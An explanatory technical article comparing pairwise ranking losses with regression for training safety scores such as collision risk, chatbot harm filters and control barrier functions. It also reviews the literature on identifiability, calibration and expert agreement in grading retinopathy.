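# Training safety-critical models to rank instead of to predict scores: when an ordering is enough and what it loses

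## Learned scores and the two ways of training them

Many safety systems make decisions using a learned score, which is a single number that a trained model gives to a case. A car computes a risk score for the traffic around it and sounds a warning when the score is high. A chatbot filter scores a draft answer for harmfulness and withholds it if the score is too high. The most direct way to train such a model is to give it cases labeled with the right score, but often nobody knows what the right score is.

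Suppose a driver watches two dashboard-camera clips, one of a lorry drifting towards the car's lane and one of a cyclist waiting at a junction. The driver can tell at once that the lorry is more dangerous, but not whether that scene has a collision probability of 0.003 or 0.03. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) take the ideal target to be the probability of a collision in the near future, given the present driving situation. They find crashes far too rare in driving logs to recover this probability moment by moment, so they train on comparisons instead.

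A collision probability is an absolute score because its value has meaning by itself. For example, 0.003 means three collisions in a thousand such moments. The driver supplies only an ordering, which shows which cases score higher than others but not by how much. How far an ordering can replace an absolute score depends on what the training leaves undetermined, which follows mathematically from the training objective.

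### Two losses

A loss is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Write $s(x)$ for the score of case $x$, with higher scores for more dangerous cases. If every case $x_i$ comes with a numerical label $y_i$, the usual choice is a regression loss, which penalises the squared distance between score and label:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(s(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

With enough data and a flexible enough model, the regression loss is lowest when the model predicts the average label of cases with the same observed features. If scenes that ended in a collision are labeled 1 and all others 0, that average is the collision probability. Regression can therefore produce an absolute score without annotators having to estimate probabilities, provided the data contain enough collisions.

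A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two cases. The common one is logistic. For a pair in which someone judged case $w$ more dangerous than case $l$, it is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(s(w)-s(l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any gap into a number between 0 and 1.

This formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a simple assumption about how judgements arise. Each case $i$ has a positive strength $u_i$, and it beats case $j$ with probability $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$. Put $u_i=e^{s_i}$ and divide top and bottom by $e^{s_i}$:

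$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}=\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

The best scores are then the ones that make the recorded judgements most probable. If the judgements are independent, their joint probability is a product, and its negative logarithm is a sum with one term $L_{\text{pair}}$ for each comparison. Maximizing this probability amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as Zhao (2026) puts it in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

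*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry model's logistic function from assumptions about how an annotator compares two cases. Every case has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal error to it, and the annotator picks the case with the higher total. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. A Gaussian distribution gives a slightly different S-shaped curve. The paper attributes the preference for the logistic curve to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

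The pairwise loss depends only on the gaps between scores. Suppose scenes A, B and C have scores 1, 2 and 4, and annotators judge B worse than A, C worse than B, and C worse than A. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, the model's probabilities for these judgements are 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, and the three losses add up to 0.489. Adding 10 to each score leaves the gaps and the total loss unchanged, whereas a regression loss with the labels 1, 2 and 4 would rise from 0 to 100. Pairwise training therefore can't choose between the two sets of scores, but a warning system that acts above a score of 5 would act on none of the scenes with the first set and all of them with the second.

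Louis Thurstone proposed the Gaussian version in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic one in 1952. In 2005 Christopher Burges and colleagues used the pairwise logistic loss to train RankNet, a neural network for ranking search results. Paul Christiano and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning in 2017. People compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, a model learned a reward from their choices, and the agent trained on that reward. Chatbot developers then used the same method to train reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers. In *Rewarding DINO* (2026), Krack, Jülg and colleagues use the RankNet loss to train a model that scores a robot arm's progress on a task from camera images. They had exact numerical rewards from a simulator but trained on their order instead, arguing that the absolute scale of a reward is not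 generally meaningful.

### What comparisons determine

Even with unlimited data, several scoring functions may fit equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much ambiguity remains for various kinds of data. For comparisons, this depends on the noise in the judgements, and surprisingly, noisy judgements can leave less ambiguity than noiseless ones.

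Suppose first that there is no noise, so everyone who compares the same two scenes judges the same one to be worse. The data then contain only an order. Any strictly increasing transformation of the correct scores preserves that order, so 1, 2, 4 fits it no better than 1, 4, 16 or 1, 2, 1000. (Skalse and colleagues score whole sequences of actions by adding up the rewards for each step, which can further limit the allowable transformations in some environments.) Doubling the scores 1, 2, 4 to 2, 4, 8 cuts the total logistic loss from 0.489 to 0.148, doubling them again cuts it further, and no finite set of scores is best. The gaps between the trained model's scores therefore depend a good deal on when the engineers stopped training and how strongly they penalised large scores.

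Noise of the right kind removes most of this freedom. If 73 out of 100 annotators call B worse than A, the Bradley–Terry formula can run backwards:

$$s_B-s_A=\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx 1$$

Stretching the gap to 2 now makes the fit worse, since it implies 88 votes where there were 73. Once a chain of comparisons links all the cases, every gap has a definite value, and the only remaining freedom is to add the same constant to every score. So noisy comparisons carry more information than perfect ones, and Skalse and colleagues prove this for their setting. The result requires unlimited data, so that every winning probability is known exactly, and noise that has the assumed form. Real data sets fall far short of the first condition. In a typical data set for a reward model, each answer appears in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues note, so the network has to estimate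 the probabilities by generalising from similar cases.

The gap between two learned scores is the log-odds that annotators rank the higher-scoring case as worse. A gap of 1 means they do so 73% of the time, and a gap of 4.6 means 99%. The gap measures how reliably one case is ranked as worse than another, not how much worse it is. If 99 of 100 annotators rank a dented bumper as worse than an undamaged car, and 99 of 100 rank a crash with fifty deaths as worse than a crash with one, both pairs get a gap of 4.6. The annotators' noise also sets the unit of the scale. A more careful team disagrees less often, so the same scenes end up further apart.

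All this assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, which a developer can check because odds multiply under the model. With scores 1, 2 and 4, B beats A at odds of about 2.7 to 1 and C beats B at 7.4 to 1, so C must beat A at 20 to 1, or 95% of the time. If annotators pick C over A only 80% of the time, no three scores fit all three pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training then aims for the closest set of winning probabilities that the model allows, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. So the scores can change when the mix of pairs changes, even if annotators' preferences within each pair stay the same.

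They also show that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly when comparisons are constructed, instead of collected from people, by drawing the winner of each pair from one pool and the loser, independently, from another. The score of a case is then the logarithm of how many times more frequent it is in the winning pool than in the losing one. If the winning pool holds crash scenes and the losing pool holds ordinary driving, the score measures how much more typical a scene is of the crash pool than of the other. How well this tracks danger depends on how the pools were put together.

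### The context offset

One free constant for a whole data set would be a small nuisance. Usually there are many more, because people compare cases within one context: two answers to the same prompt, or two moments of the same drive. Let $s(x,y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and add to it any function $c(x)$ of the prompt alone. As Zhao shows, the addition cancels in every comparison:

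$$\bigl[s(x,y_1)+c(x)\bigr]-\bigl[s(x,y_2)+c(x)\bigr]=s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2)$$

The constant $c(x)$ is a context offset. A data set with a thousand prompts and no comparisons across prompts leaves a thousand of these offsets undetermined, and no term in the loss relates them to each other. Skalse and colleagues also prove the converse for Bradley–Terry choice probabilities, that adding a constant is the only change to the scores within one context that leaves these probabilities unchanged.

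Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, give an example with two prompts. The good and bad answers to the first prompt score 101 and 100, and those to the second score 1 and 0. Both pairs are in the right order, so accuracy within prompts, the usual test, is 100%. When each good answer is compared with each bad one, across prompts as well, only three of the four comparisons are right, because the good answer to the second prompt scores 1 and the bad answer to the first scores 100. This doesn't affect a system that picks the better of two answers to one prompt, but it does affect a system that acts at a threshold score. With a threshold of 50, that system accepts both answers to the first prompt and rejects both answers to the second.

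The Bradley–Terry model does not require the compared responses to share a prompt, and Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason for that restriction. Each comparison between responses to two different prompts also constrains the difference between those prompts' offsets.

### Values, differences and order

The word "pairwise" covers two kinds of training that lose different things. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study a method that looks at pairs but keeps the numbers. For two cases $a$ and $b$ in the same context, with labels $y_a$ and $y_b$, it penalises

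$$\Bigl(\bigl[s(a)-s(b)\bigr]-\bigl[y_a-y_b\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

This is difference regression. If A, B and C are labelled 1, 2 and 4, it does not penalize the scores 11, 12 and 14, because only the differences between scores matter, but it does penalize 1, 2 and 1000. A logistic loss trained only on the judgments "B is worse than A" and "C is worse than B" does not penalize that large gap. A reader told only that a model was "trained on pairs" therefore cannot know whether the training used the size of the gaps.

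| What the label contains | Usual loss | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute value ("this scene is a 4") | Regression loss | Nothing |
| A numerical difference ("2 points worse") | Difference regression | One constant per context |
| Order alone, with Bradley–Terry noise | Pairwise logistic loss | One constant per context; the gaps measure reliability |
| Order alone, without noise | Pairwise logistic loss | Any strictly increasing transformation, separately in each context |

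Developers often move down the table by choice. Lee and colleagues list several projects that had numerical ratings or computed values and deliberately turned them into pairs. A developer who converts numbers into verdicts by always picking the higher one ends up in the bottom row, unless noise in the numbers makes some verdicts vary.

### Discrimination and calibration

Two properties of a finished score correspond to these kinds of information. Discrimination is how well the score ranks dangerous cases above safe ones. A common measure is the share of pairs of one dangerous and one safe case that the score orders correctly. Calibration is how closely predicted values match observed frequencies or averages. For example, among scenes with a predicted collision probability of 0.003, about three in a thousand should end in a collision.

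A model can have good discrimination without good calibration, and vice versa. If every probability from a well-calibrated model is divided by ten, discrimination stays the same but every risk is ten times too low. A model that gives every scene the average collision rate is perfectly calibrated over all scenes but cannot tell a near-crash from an empty road. Comparisons can train discrimination directly because a strictly increasing transformation of the scores never affects it. They cannot train calibration to collision frequencies in the same way.

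Confusion arises because a pairwise model can be calibrated in another sense. Its score gaps imply winning probabilities, which one can check against how often the higher-scored case wins. Krack and colleagues test their robot scores for both discrimination and calibration. For discrimination, they count how many pairs of images the model orders correctly, and the share exceeds 80% when the true rewards differ by between 0.06 and 0.7 on a normalised scale. For calibration, they first fit a correction to the score gaps on part of the evaluation data. On the rest, the winning probabilities are off by an average of 4.3 percentage points with a single scaling factor as the correction, and by 0.1 points with a flexible increasing curve. These errors are small, but they are errors in the chance that one state has a higher reward than another. A score of 2.5 from the same model could still belong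 to a robot that has barely started or to one that has nearly finished.

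## Checking what the decision needs from the score

Whether a missing scale is harmful depends on how the decision uses the scores, so developers can check this before collecting labels. They write down the rule that turns scores into actions and work out which changes to the scores would leave every action the same. If training also leaves the scores free to change in ways that would alter an action, the system's behaviour depends partly on accidents, such as when training stopped.

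If a car picks the least risky of four manoeuvres, doubling every risk score doesn't change its choice. If it brakes whenever the score exceeds 5, doubling the scores can make it brake when it otherwise wouldn't. Noiseless comparisons don't determine the scale of the scores, so they can be enough for picking a manoeuvre but not for applying the braking threshold.

| Decision | Changes to the scores that leave every decision the same | What the scores must get right |
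|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of a list in one context | Any strictly increasing transformation, even a different one in each context | The order within each context |
| Inspect the worst $k$ cases across contexts | Any strictly increasing transformation, the same in every context | One order across all contexts |
| Raise an alarm above a fixed threshold | The same, provided the threshold stays where it is | One order and one point on the scale |
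| Raise an alarm at a cost-based probability | The same while the costs are fixed; none if they vary widely from case to case | The point where the probability reaches the target, or the probabilities themselves |
| Choose an action when the state is uncertain | Multiplying all scores by one positive number and adding a constant | The relative sizes of the gaps |
| Add the scores for several hazards or objectives | A separate constant for each score, but one positive factor for all of them | Gaps in a common unit |
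| Keep expected harm below a limit | Stretching or shrinking all distances from the limit by one factor | The relative sizes of the distances from the limit |

The table orders the decisions only roughly from least to most demanding, because some need different information rather than more. An alarm needs a fixed point on the scale but not the sizes of the gaps, while a choice under uncertainty needs those sizes and can do without the fixed point.

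### Picking the best option

Operations researchers have studied the least demanding case as decision-focused learning. A model predicts unknown quantities, such as tomorrow's electricity prices, and a solver uses them to find the cheapest schedule for a set of machines. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a ranking problem. The relevant measure is regret, the true cost of the chosen schedule minus the true cost of the best one. Regret is zero if the predictions put the best feasible schedule first, even if they get most of the order wrong.

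Their worked example has two options, each of which can be taken or left. Their true costs are 2 and −5, where a negative cost is a saving, so the best decision is to take only the second. One model predicts costs of −1 and 1, and another predicts 5 and −11. Both have a squared error of 45, but the first model leads the solver to take only the first option, with a regret of 7, while the second model leads it to the best decision.

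In experiments with historical electricity prices, a model trained with a pairwise loss on schedules chose schedules that cost about 1.3% more than the optimum in one scheduling problem, against 1.6% for a model trained to predict prices by squared error. Squared error did slightly better on a route-finding problem where the model could represent the true costs exactly, so the benefit of ranking was modest. Doubling all costs does not change the cheapest schedule, so a model can learn the right order without learning the actual prices. Mandi and colleagues found that the models trained on order alone predicted those prices badly. When they mixed the two losses, putting more weight on ranking lowered regret but made the price predictions worse.

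Regret is hard to train on because it stays constant until the chosen schedule changes, then jumps. Substitutes include ranking losses and *SPO+*, a convex upper bound on the regret. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) describes *SPO+* as one of the most widely used substitutes.

Someone who wants to choose routes by comparisons alone must compare whole routes, because the order of the individual stretches doesn't determine which route is safer. Suppose route X has two stretches with risks 1 and 5, and route Y has two with risks 2 and 3. Y is safer, with a total of 5 against 6. If the risk of X's second stretch falls from 5 to 3.5, the four stretches keep their order, but X is now safer, with a total of 4.5. Likewise, any system that picks from a short list of manoeuvres, as aircraft collision avoidance does, must compare whole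 manoeuvres.

### Cases from different contexts

Suppose a chatbot company's reviewers want to read the worst answers of the day, or a filter blocks every answer above a single harmfulness score. Both decisions require comparing answers to different prompts. Training data that only compare answers to the same prompt cannot support either decision.

Ranking data can't determine whether an answer falls above or below a threshold, because the context offset is free. If an answer has score $s$ and the threshold is $t$, an offset of $t-s+1$ puts the answer above the threshold and an offset of $t-s-1$ puts it below. The two resulting models are equally good, but one blocks the answer and the other lets it through. More data of the same kind does not help. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about subject areas, where there is no basis for comparing scores across two domains if training never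 compares answers across them.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much this matters in practice. It used HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the best 30% of all answers, the reverse of inspecting the worst. One group of models trained on the full ratings. A second group trained with the same data and settings, except that the loss left out each prompt's average rating, which amounts to difference regression. At the larger of two model sizes, the second group ordered 76.1% of the pairs within prompts correctly, slightly more than the first group's 75.3%. But the answers it kept had an average rating of 3.23, against 3.35 for the first group. Random selection would have given 2.85, so leaving out the prompt averages removed about a quarter of the gain over random selection.

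The offset can carry useful information even when the loss leaves it open. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also took six published reward models, three of them trained on preference pairs, and removed the offset by subtracting each prompt's average score on a separate set of answers. The quality of the selected answers fell for all six, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The networks had evidently learned something useful about which prompts get good answers, although the pairwise loss does not directly train for this. Relying on this would be unwise, because in a second collection, HelpSteer2, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, but 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores was still between prompts.

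The share of answers that a fixed threshold kept also changed between the collections. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, which is tolerable, but on HelpSteer2 it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better answers, since the two collections drew theirs from different sources, but a developer who expected to keep 30% would have kept far more.

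One possible solution is to train on labels that share a common scale. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used users' follow-up messages to infer their satisfaction with each answer on a four-step scale, and trained on those steps instead of on pairs. The resulting score separated welcome from unwelcome answers across conversations better than conventional reward models did. However, that test used the same kind of label as the training. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included the model in their HelpSteer comparison, the answers it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other models.

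When reviewers inspect only the worst cases, it also matters where in the list the errors fall. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are dangerous, and reviewers have time for 10. If the model ranks 10 harmless cases first, then the 10 dangerous ones, then the rest, it correctly orders 99% of the pairs of a dangerous and a harmless case, but the reviewers find none of the dangerous cases. The ordinary pairwise loss gives no extra weight to mistakes at the top. In its simulations, *Beyond Surrogates* (2026) models pairwise training as insensitive to position and contrasts it with listwise losses, which work on a whole ordered list and constrain the top most strongly.

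Sometimes scoring each case separately is not enough, however the scores are chosen. If the ten worst cases are ten copies of one fault, reviewers would learn more from a varied list. In *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (2020), Calauzènes and Usunier work out which ranking tasks can be solved by giving each item an expected utility and sorting. This works for getting as many relevant items as possible into the top $K$. It fails when some people searching for "jaguar" mean the animal and others mean the car, because the value of one result depends on which others are already in the list. They also prove that, with unlimited data, a suitable regression can solve any task that a convex ranking loss can. So developers who choose a convex ranking loss over regression have to justify it on the grounds that the model learns more from limited data, or that only comparisons are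 available.

### Alarms and their costs

A threshold has to come from somewhere, and the usual source is the cost of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a missed collision costs 99, a false alarm costs 1 and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of a collision is $p$, an alarm has an expected cost of $1-p$ and silence has an expected cost of $99p$. The alarm is cheaper when

$$1-p<99p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>0.01$$

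Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, in which correct decisions may have costs as well:

$$p^*=\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}-C_{\text{correct silence}}}{\bigl(C_{\text{false alarm}}-C_{\text{correct silence}}\bigr)+\bigl(C_{\text{miss}}-C_{\text{correct alarm}}\bigr)}$$

If drivers avoid only half of the collisions that the system warns them about, a correct alarm still costs 49.5 on average, and the threshold rises to $1/50.5$, or about 0.02. Multiplying all four costs by 10, or adding 7 to each, leaves every decision the same.

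An ordering does not locate the point where $p$ reaches 0.01. A model might rank a million scenes perfectly, and the alarm threshold could still belong just below the top ten scenes or just below the top ten thousand. If the costs never change, that point is the only thing the decision needs beyond the ordering. Naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of statistical model, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Elkan advises keeping their ranking and finding by experiment which score corresponds to the probability threshold set by the costs.

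The point in the ordering at which the alarm should sound can move while the ordering stays the same. Suppose collisions become ten times as common, perhaps because of ice, while dangerous scenes and safe scenes each look as they did before. The odds of a collision then rise about tenfold in every scene. A developer who tested only the ranking would see no change, but the alarm should now sound in scenes that used to have a collision probability of only 0.001.

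A decision needs still more from the score when costs differ from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse credit card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing an honest one loses it $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of the amount. To maximize expected value, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds 15.5%, and a $10,000 payment if it exceeds 2.1%. Because the threshold changes with the amount, locating one point on the score is no longer enough, and the bank needs probabilities that are right over the whole range of thresholds.

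### Choosing when the state is uncertain

A car detects an object on the road that is equally likely to be a cardboard box or a concrete block. It can brake, which causes some discomfort and a small risk of being hit from behind, or swerve, which turns out well for one of the two objects and badly for the other. Higher values mean better outcomes.

| Action | Value in the good state | Value in the bad state | Expected value |
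|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Swerve | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve, with a milder bad outcome | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |

Braking is better if a bad swerve scores −10, but swerving is better if it scores −3. The order of the outcomes is the same in both cases, with a clean swerve best, braking second and a bad swerve worst. Even perfect, unlimited comparisons of these outcomes therefore could not determine whether the car should brake or swerve.

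If $q$ is the probability of the bad outcome, swerving is worth $-10q$ and is as good as braking at $q=0.2$. If that outcome is the milder one, swerving is worth $-3q$ and is as good as braking at $q=0.67$. So an engineer could recover the relative gaps between outcomes, which the ranking omits, by asking people how large a risk of the bad outcome they would accept to avoid braking.

In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern generalised this reasoning by proving that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy four consistency axioms acts as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function $u$. The choices determine $u$ except for its zero and its unit. Replacing $u$ with $au+b$, where $a>0$, leaves the choices the same, but other increasing transformations can change them. If nothing is uncertain, every increasing transformation gives the same choices, so economists can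 describe choice under certainty with ordinal utility, which is only an ordering of the options.

Noisy comparisons determine the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores, but those gaps measure how reliably judges rank one item above another, not the difference in harm. An expected value computed from the scores therefore can't be treated as an expected utility.

An order is still enough in some cases. If swerving led to 0 or −1, both better than braking, no increasing transformation could make braking the better choice. More generally, an order settles the choice when one action is at least as likely as the other to reach each level of value. A developer could also choose by comparing only the worst outcomes, which requires nothing beyond the order. But the car would then brake in both versions of the example, and would keep braking however unlikely the bad state became.

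Another possibility is to have people compare the actions themselves with the uncertainty included, for example by asking whether it is better to brake or to swerve given an even chance of a box or a block. The decision is then again a matter of picking the best option from a list, so an ordering is enough. However, the annotators have to weigh the probabilities in their heads, and their comparisons no longer apply when the probabilities change.

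### Adding scores and limiting harm

Many systems add up several scores, such as one for collision risk and one for rollover risk. Suppose manoeuvre A scores 1 for collision and 4 for rollover, and manoeuvre B scores 3 and 1. The system picks B because its total is lower, 4 against 5. If all collision scores double, A totals 6 and B totals 7, so the system picks A, although the ranking for each risk is unchanged.

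With pairwise training, such a doubling can come from the annotators, because the score's unit depends on how noisy their judgements are. If the people who judge collisions are more consistent than those who judge rollovers, collisions will count for more in the total, whether or not they matter more. The developer can correct this by multiplying one score by a weight, but choosing the weight means deciding how much rollover risk is as bad as a given amount of collision risk. Adding a constant to one of the scores doesn't change the order of the totals, since it raises every manoeuvre's total equally.

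To check a limit on expected harm, a score must show both the size of the gaps between answers and where the answers sit relative to a fixed point. Suppose a company requires the average harm of its chatbot's answers to stay below 1. If 99 answers have a harm of 0 and one has a harm of 50, the average is 0.5 and the chatbot passes. If the one bad answer has a harm of 200, the average is 2 and it fails. The order of the answers is the same in both cases. A filter that blocks any single answer with a harm above 10 would also act the same way in both, because it doesn't weigh one very harmful answer against many harmless ones.

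If a decision depends on whether the average score is above a limit, multiplying every score's distance from that limit by the same positive factor doesn't change the result. This no longer holds if the limit applies to the total score and the number of answers varies. Adding 0.01 to every score, for example, raises the total by 10 on a day with 1,000 answers and by 1,000 on a day with 100,000.

### Safety filters

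A safety filter corrects the commands of a driving program or a robot controller when they would take the vehicle or robot out of a set of safe states. Engineers describe this set with a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is at least zero in safe states and negative elsewhere, so a high value means safety. For a slow vehicle that can change its speed instantly, $h$ could be the distance to the obstacle ahead minus 5 metres.

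The filter only allows commands under which

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. If a suitable command exists in every state, $h$ is a control barrier function, in essence as *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) defines it. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary, $\alpha(h)$ is zero, so $h$ cannot fall any further and the vehicle stays in the safe set. *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) relates this to an older result, Nagumo's condition, by which the motion at the boundary must not point outward.

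Now replace $h$ by $\varphi(h)$, where $\varphi$ is smooth, has a positive slope everywhere and satisfies $\varphi(0)=0$. The new function has the same sign as $h$ in every state, so it describes the same safe set. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\varphi(h)=\varphi'(h)\,\dot h\ \ge\ -\varphi'(h)\,\alpha(h)$$

The right-hand side is again zero at the boundary and negative inside the safe set, so the condition has the same form, with $\beta(\varphi(h))=\varphi'(h)\,\alpha(h)$ in place of $\alpha(h)$. If $\beta$ is not increasing everywhere, a larger function that is increasing and zero at zero can replace it. The guarantee therefore still holds. Assuming only that $\varphi$ is increasing would not be enough, because $\varphi(h)=h^3$ is increasing but has zero slope at the boundary, where the condition would then permit any command.

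The zero matters so much because the condition only prevents $h$ from falling below that level. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) contrasts it with an earlier condition, $\dot h\ge 0$, under which $h$ could not decrease anywhere in the safe set. Under that rule, a vehicle could never move closer to an obstacle, even one a kilometre away.

Shifting the zero of $h$ removes the guarantee. If the filter uses $h+3$, its boundary lies where $h=-3$, so the vehicle can come as close as 2 metres to the obstacle instead of 5. Using $h-3$ moves the boundary out to a more cautious 8 metres. But the original condition allowed $h$ to fall at that distance, so it doesn't guarantee that any command can keep the vehicle outside the new boundary. A faster vehicle with limited brakes may have no such command.

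A transformation that fixes zero preserves safety but can change how the vehicle drives. With $\alpha(h)=h$, a vehicle 20 metres from the boundary may approach it at up to 20 metres per second. If the engineer replaces $h$ with $h+h^2/20$ and keeps the same $\alpha$, the new function has value 40 and slope 3 at 20 metres, so the speed limit there is $40/3$, or about 13 metres per second. The vehicle is still safe but slows down earlier.

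The dangerous error in a learned $h$ is therefore an offset that differs between contexts, which comparisons within a context cannot detect. If annotators only compare moments from the same drive, each drive has its own offset, and the same filter may keep 5 metres from obstacles in one drive and 2 metres in another.

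## Asking people for comparisons or for ratings

Many developers collect comparisons because they believe that people compare better than they rate. One reason is that raters may use the same scale differently, so that one person's 4 is another's 2. There is good evidence for this belief from medicine, but it supports a narrower claim than developers often take from it.

### Doctors who agree on the order

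Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease in which blood vessels grow abnormally in the retinas of premature babies. It can blind them if untreated. One of the main signs that a baby needs treatment is "plus disease", in which the vessels at the back of the eye become wide and twisted. Doctors classify images of the retina as normal, pre-plus or plus.

Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, asked six experts, each with at least ten years of experience with the disease, to classify 34 images and compare them in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking with the Elo method, which chess federations use to rate players from game results.

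The experts agreed poorly on the classes. Their mean weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for individual pairs of experts ranged from 0.06 to 0.63. The experts agreed much better on the rankings, with a mean correlation of 0.84 and a range from 0.74 to 0.93.

Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues explain the difference in a companion paper with the same main title. They had eight experts classify images, then ordered the images by average severity. Each expert had consistent cut-offs, but the cut-offs differed between experts. A statistical model with one number for each image and one for each expert accounted for 82% of the variation in the grades in one set of images and 66% in another.

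Experts' cut-offs also move over time. Moleta, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in a third paper titled *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, compared how experts graded the same 34 images in 2007 and in 2016. The 2016 group gave 30 of the images a higher average grade, yet the two groups' severity orders had a rank correlation of 0.94. A model trained on the 2007 classes would therefore diagnose the disease later than the 2016 experts did, even if it ordered the images the same way.

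It is tempting to compare 0.27 with 0.84 and conclude that people are three times better at comparing. But kappa penalises different cut-offs, while a correlation between rankings ignores them. Suppose two doctors put ten images in exactly the same order, and one diagnoses plus disease in the worst seven and the other in the worst three. They agree on six of the ten images. Doctors who made those diagnoses at random would agree on 42% of images, so

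$$\kappa=\frac{0.60-0.42}{1-0.42}\approx 0.31$$

although the doctors' rankings are identical. The two tasks also take different amounts of work. An expert who goes through every pair of 34 images makes 561 comparisons, so single mistakes average out, whereas classifying the images takes 34 judgements. When Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues ranked the images by their average class instead, the result had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from comparisons. So the studies show that experts share an order more than they share cut-offs, but not that comparing produces a much better order than averaging several people's ratings.

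More recent studies find better agreement on the classes. In *SmartPlus* (2025), Sharafi, Ebrahimiadib and colleagues had four experts grade 76 images on a five-step scale, and the weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.42 to 0.63. In Norway, Austeng and colleagues used 180 images to test all 15 ophthalmologists who independently decide on treatment for the disease. According to The Ophthalmologist's *ROP Variability Across Norway* (2026), these doctors agreed well on clearly normal and clearly diseased eyes and less well near the boundaries between classes. On average, they diagnosed pre-plus and plus disease less often than in the American reference standard, so countries may differ in their cut-offs.

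But different cut-offs don't always explain different decisions. Austeng and colleagues ran their test because one Norwegian region treated more babies than known risk factors could explain. But the doctors in that region were the most reluctant to diagnose plus disease in the test, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *The mystery of the eye disease that can make infants blind* (2026).

### What ratings add to an order

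*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that keeping only the order of each person's ratings discards usable information, even when everyone distorts the scale in their own way. The paper assumes that case $i$ has a true value $x_i$ and that rater $j$ reports $f_j(x_i)$, where $f_j$ can be any strictly increasing function, even one that an adversary picks to defeat the method.

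In the simplest case, two raters each rate one of two traffic clips, assigned by coin toss. Neither rater sees both clips, so a method that uses only orderings has to guess which clip is more dangerous. Picking the clip with the higher rating may be no better. If the true values lie between 0 and 1, and one rater reports them exactly while the other adds 1, the second rater's clip always gets the higher rating but is the more dangerous one only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

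Their trick is to choose at random, but to lean towards the higher rating more strongly when the gap is large. If the ratings are $y_1$ and $y_2$, the method picks the higher-rated clip with probability

$$\frac{1+w(|y_1-y_2|)}{2},\qquad\text{for example with } w(d)=\frac{d}{1+d}$$

and otherwise picks the other one. To see why this works, suppose clip 1 is truly more dangerous. Depending on the coin toss, its rating minus the rating of clip 2 is either

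$$d_A=f_1(x_1)-f_2(x_2)\qquad\text{or}\qquad d_B=f_2(x_1)-f_1(x_2)$$

These two differences add up to

$$d_A+d_B=\bigl[f_1(x_1)-f_1(x_2)\bigr]+\bigl[f_2(x_1)-f_2(x_2)\bigr]>0$$

because each rater, shown both clips, would rate clip 1 higher. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are both positive, the higher rating points to the right clip whichever way the coin lands. If one is negative, the positive one must be larger in size. The method therefore trusts the higher rating more when that rating is right than when it is wrong.

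For example, two clips might have true values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the second rater might add 1 to the true value. If the second rater gets the milder clip, the ratings are 0.8 and 1.3, the gap is 0.5, and the method picks the right clip with probability 1/3. If the second rater gets the more dangerous clip, the ratings are 1.8 and 0.3, the gap is 1.5, and the probability is 4/5. On average the method is right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

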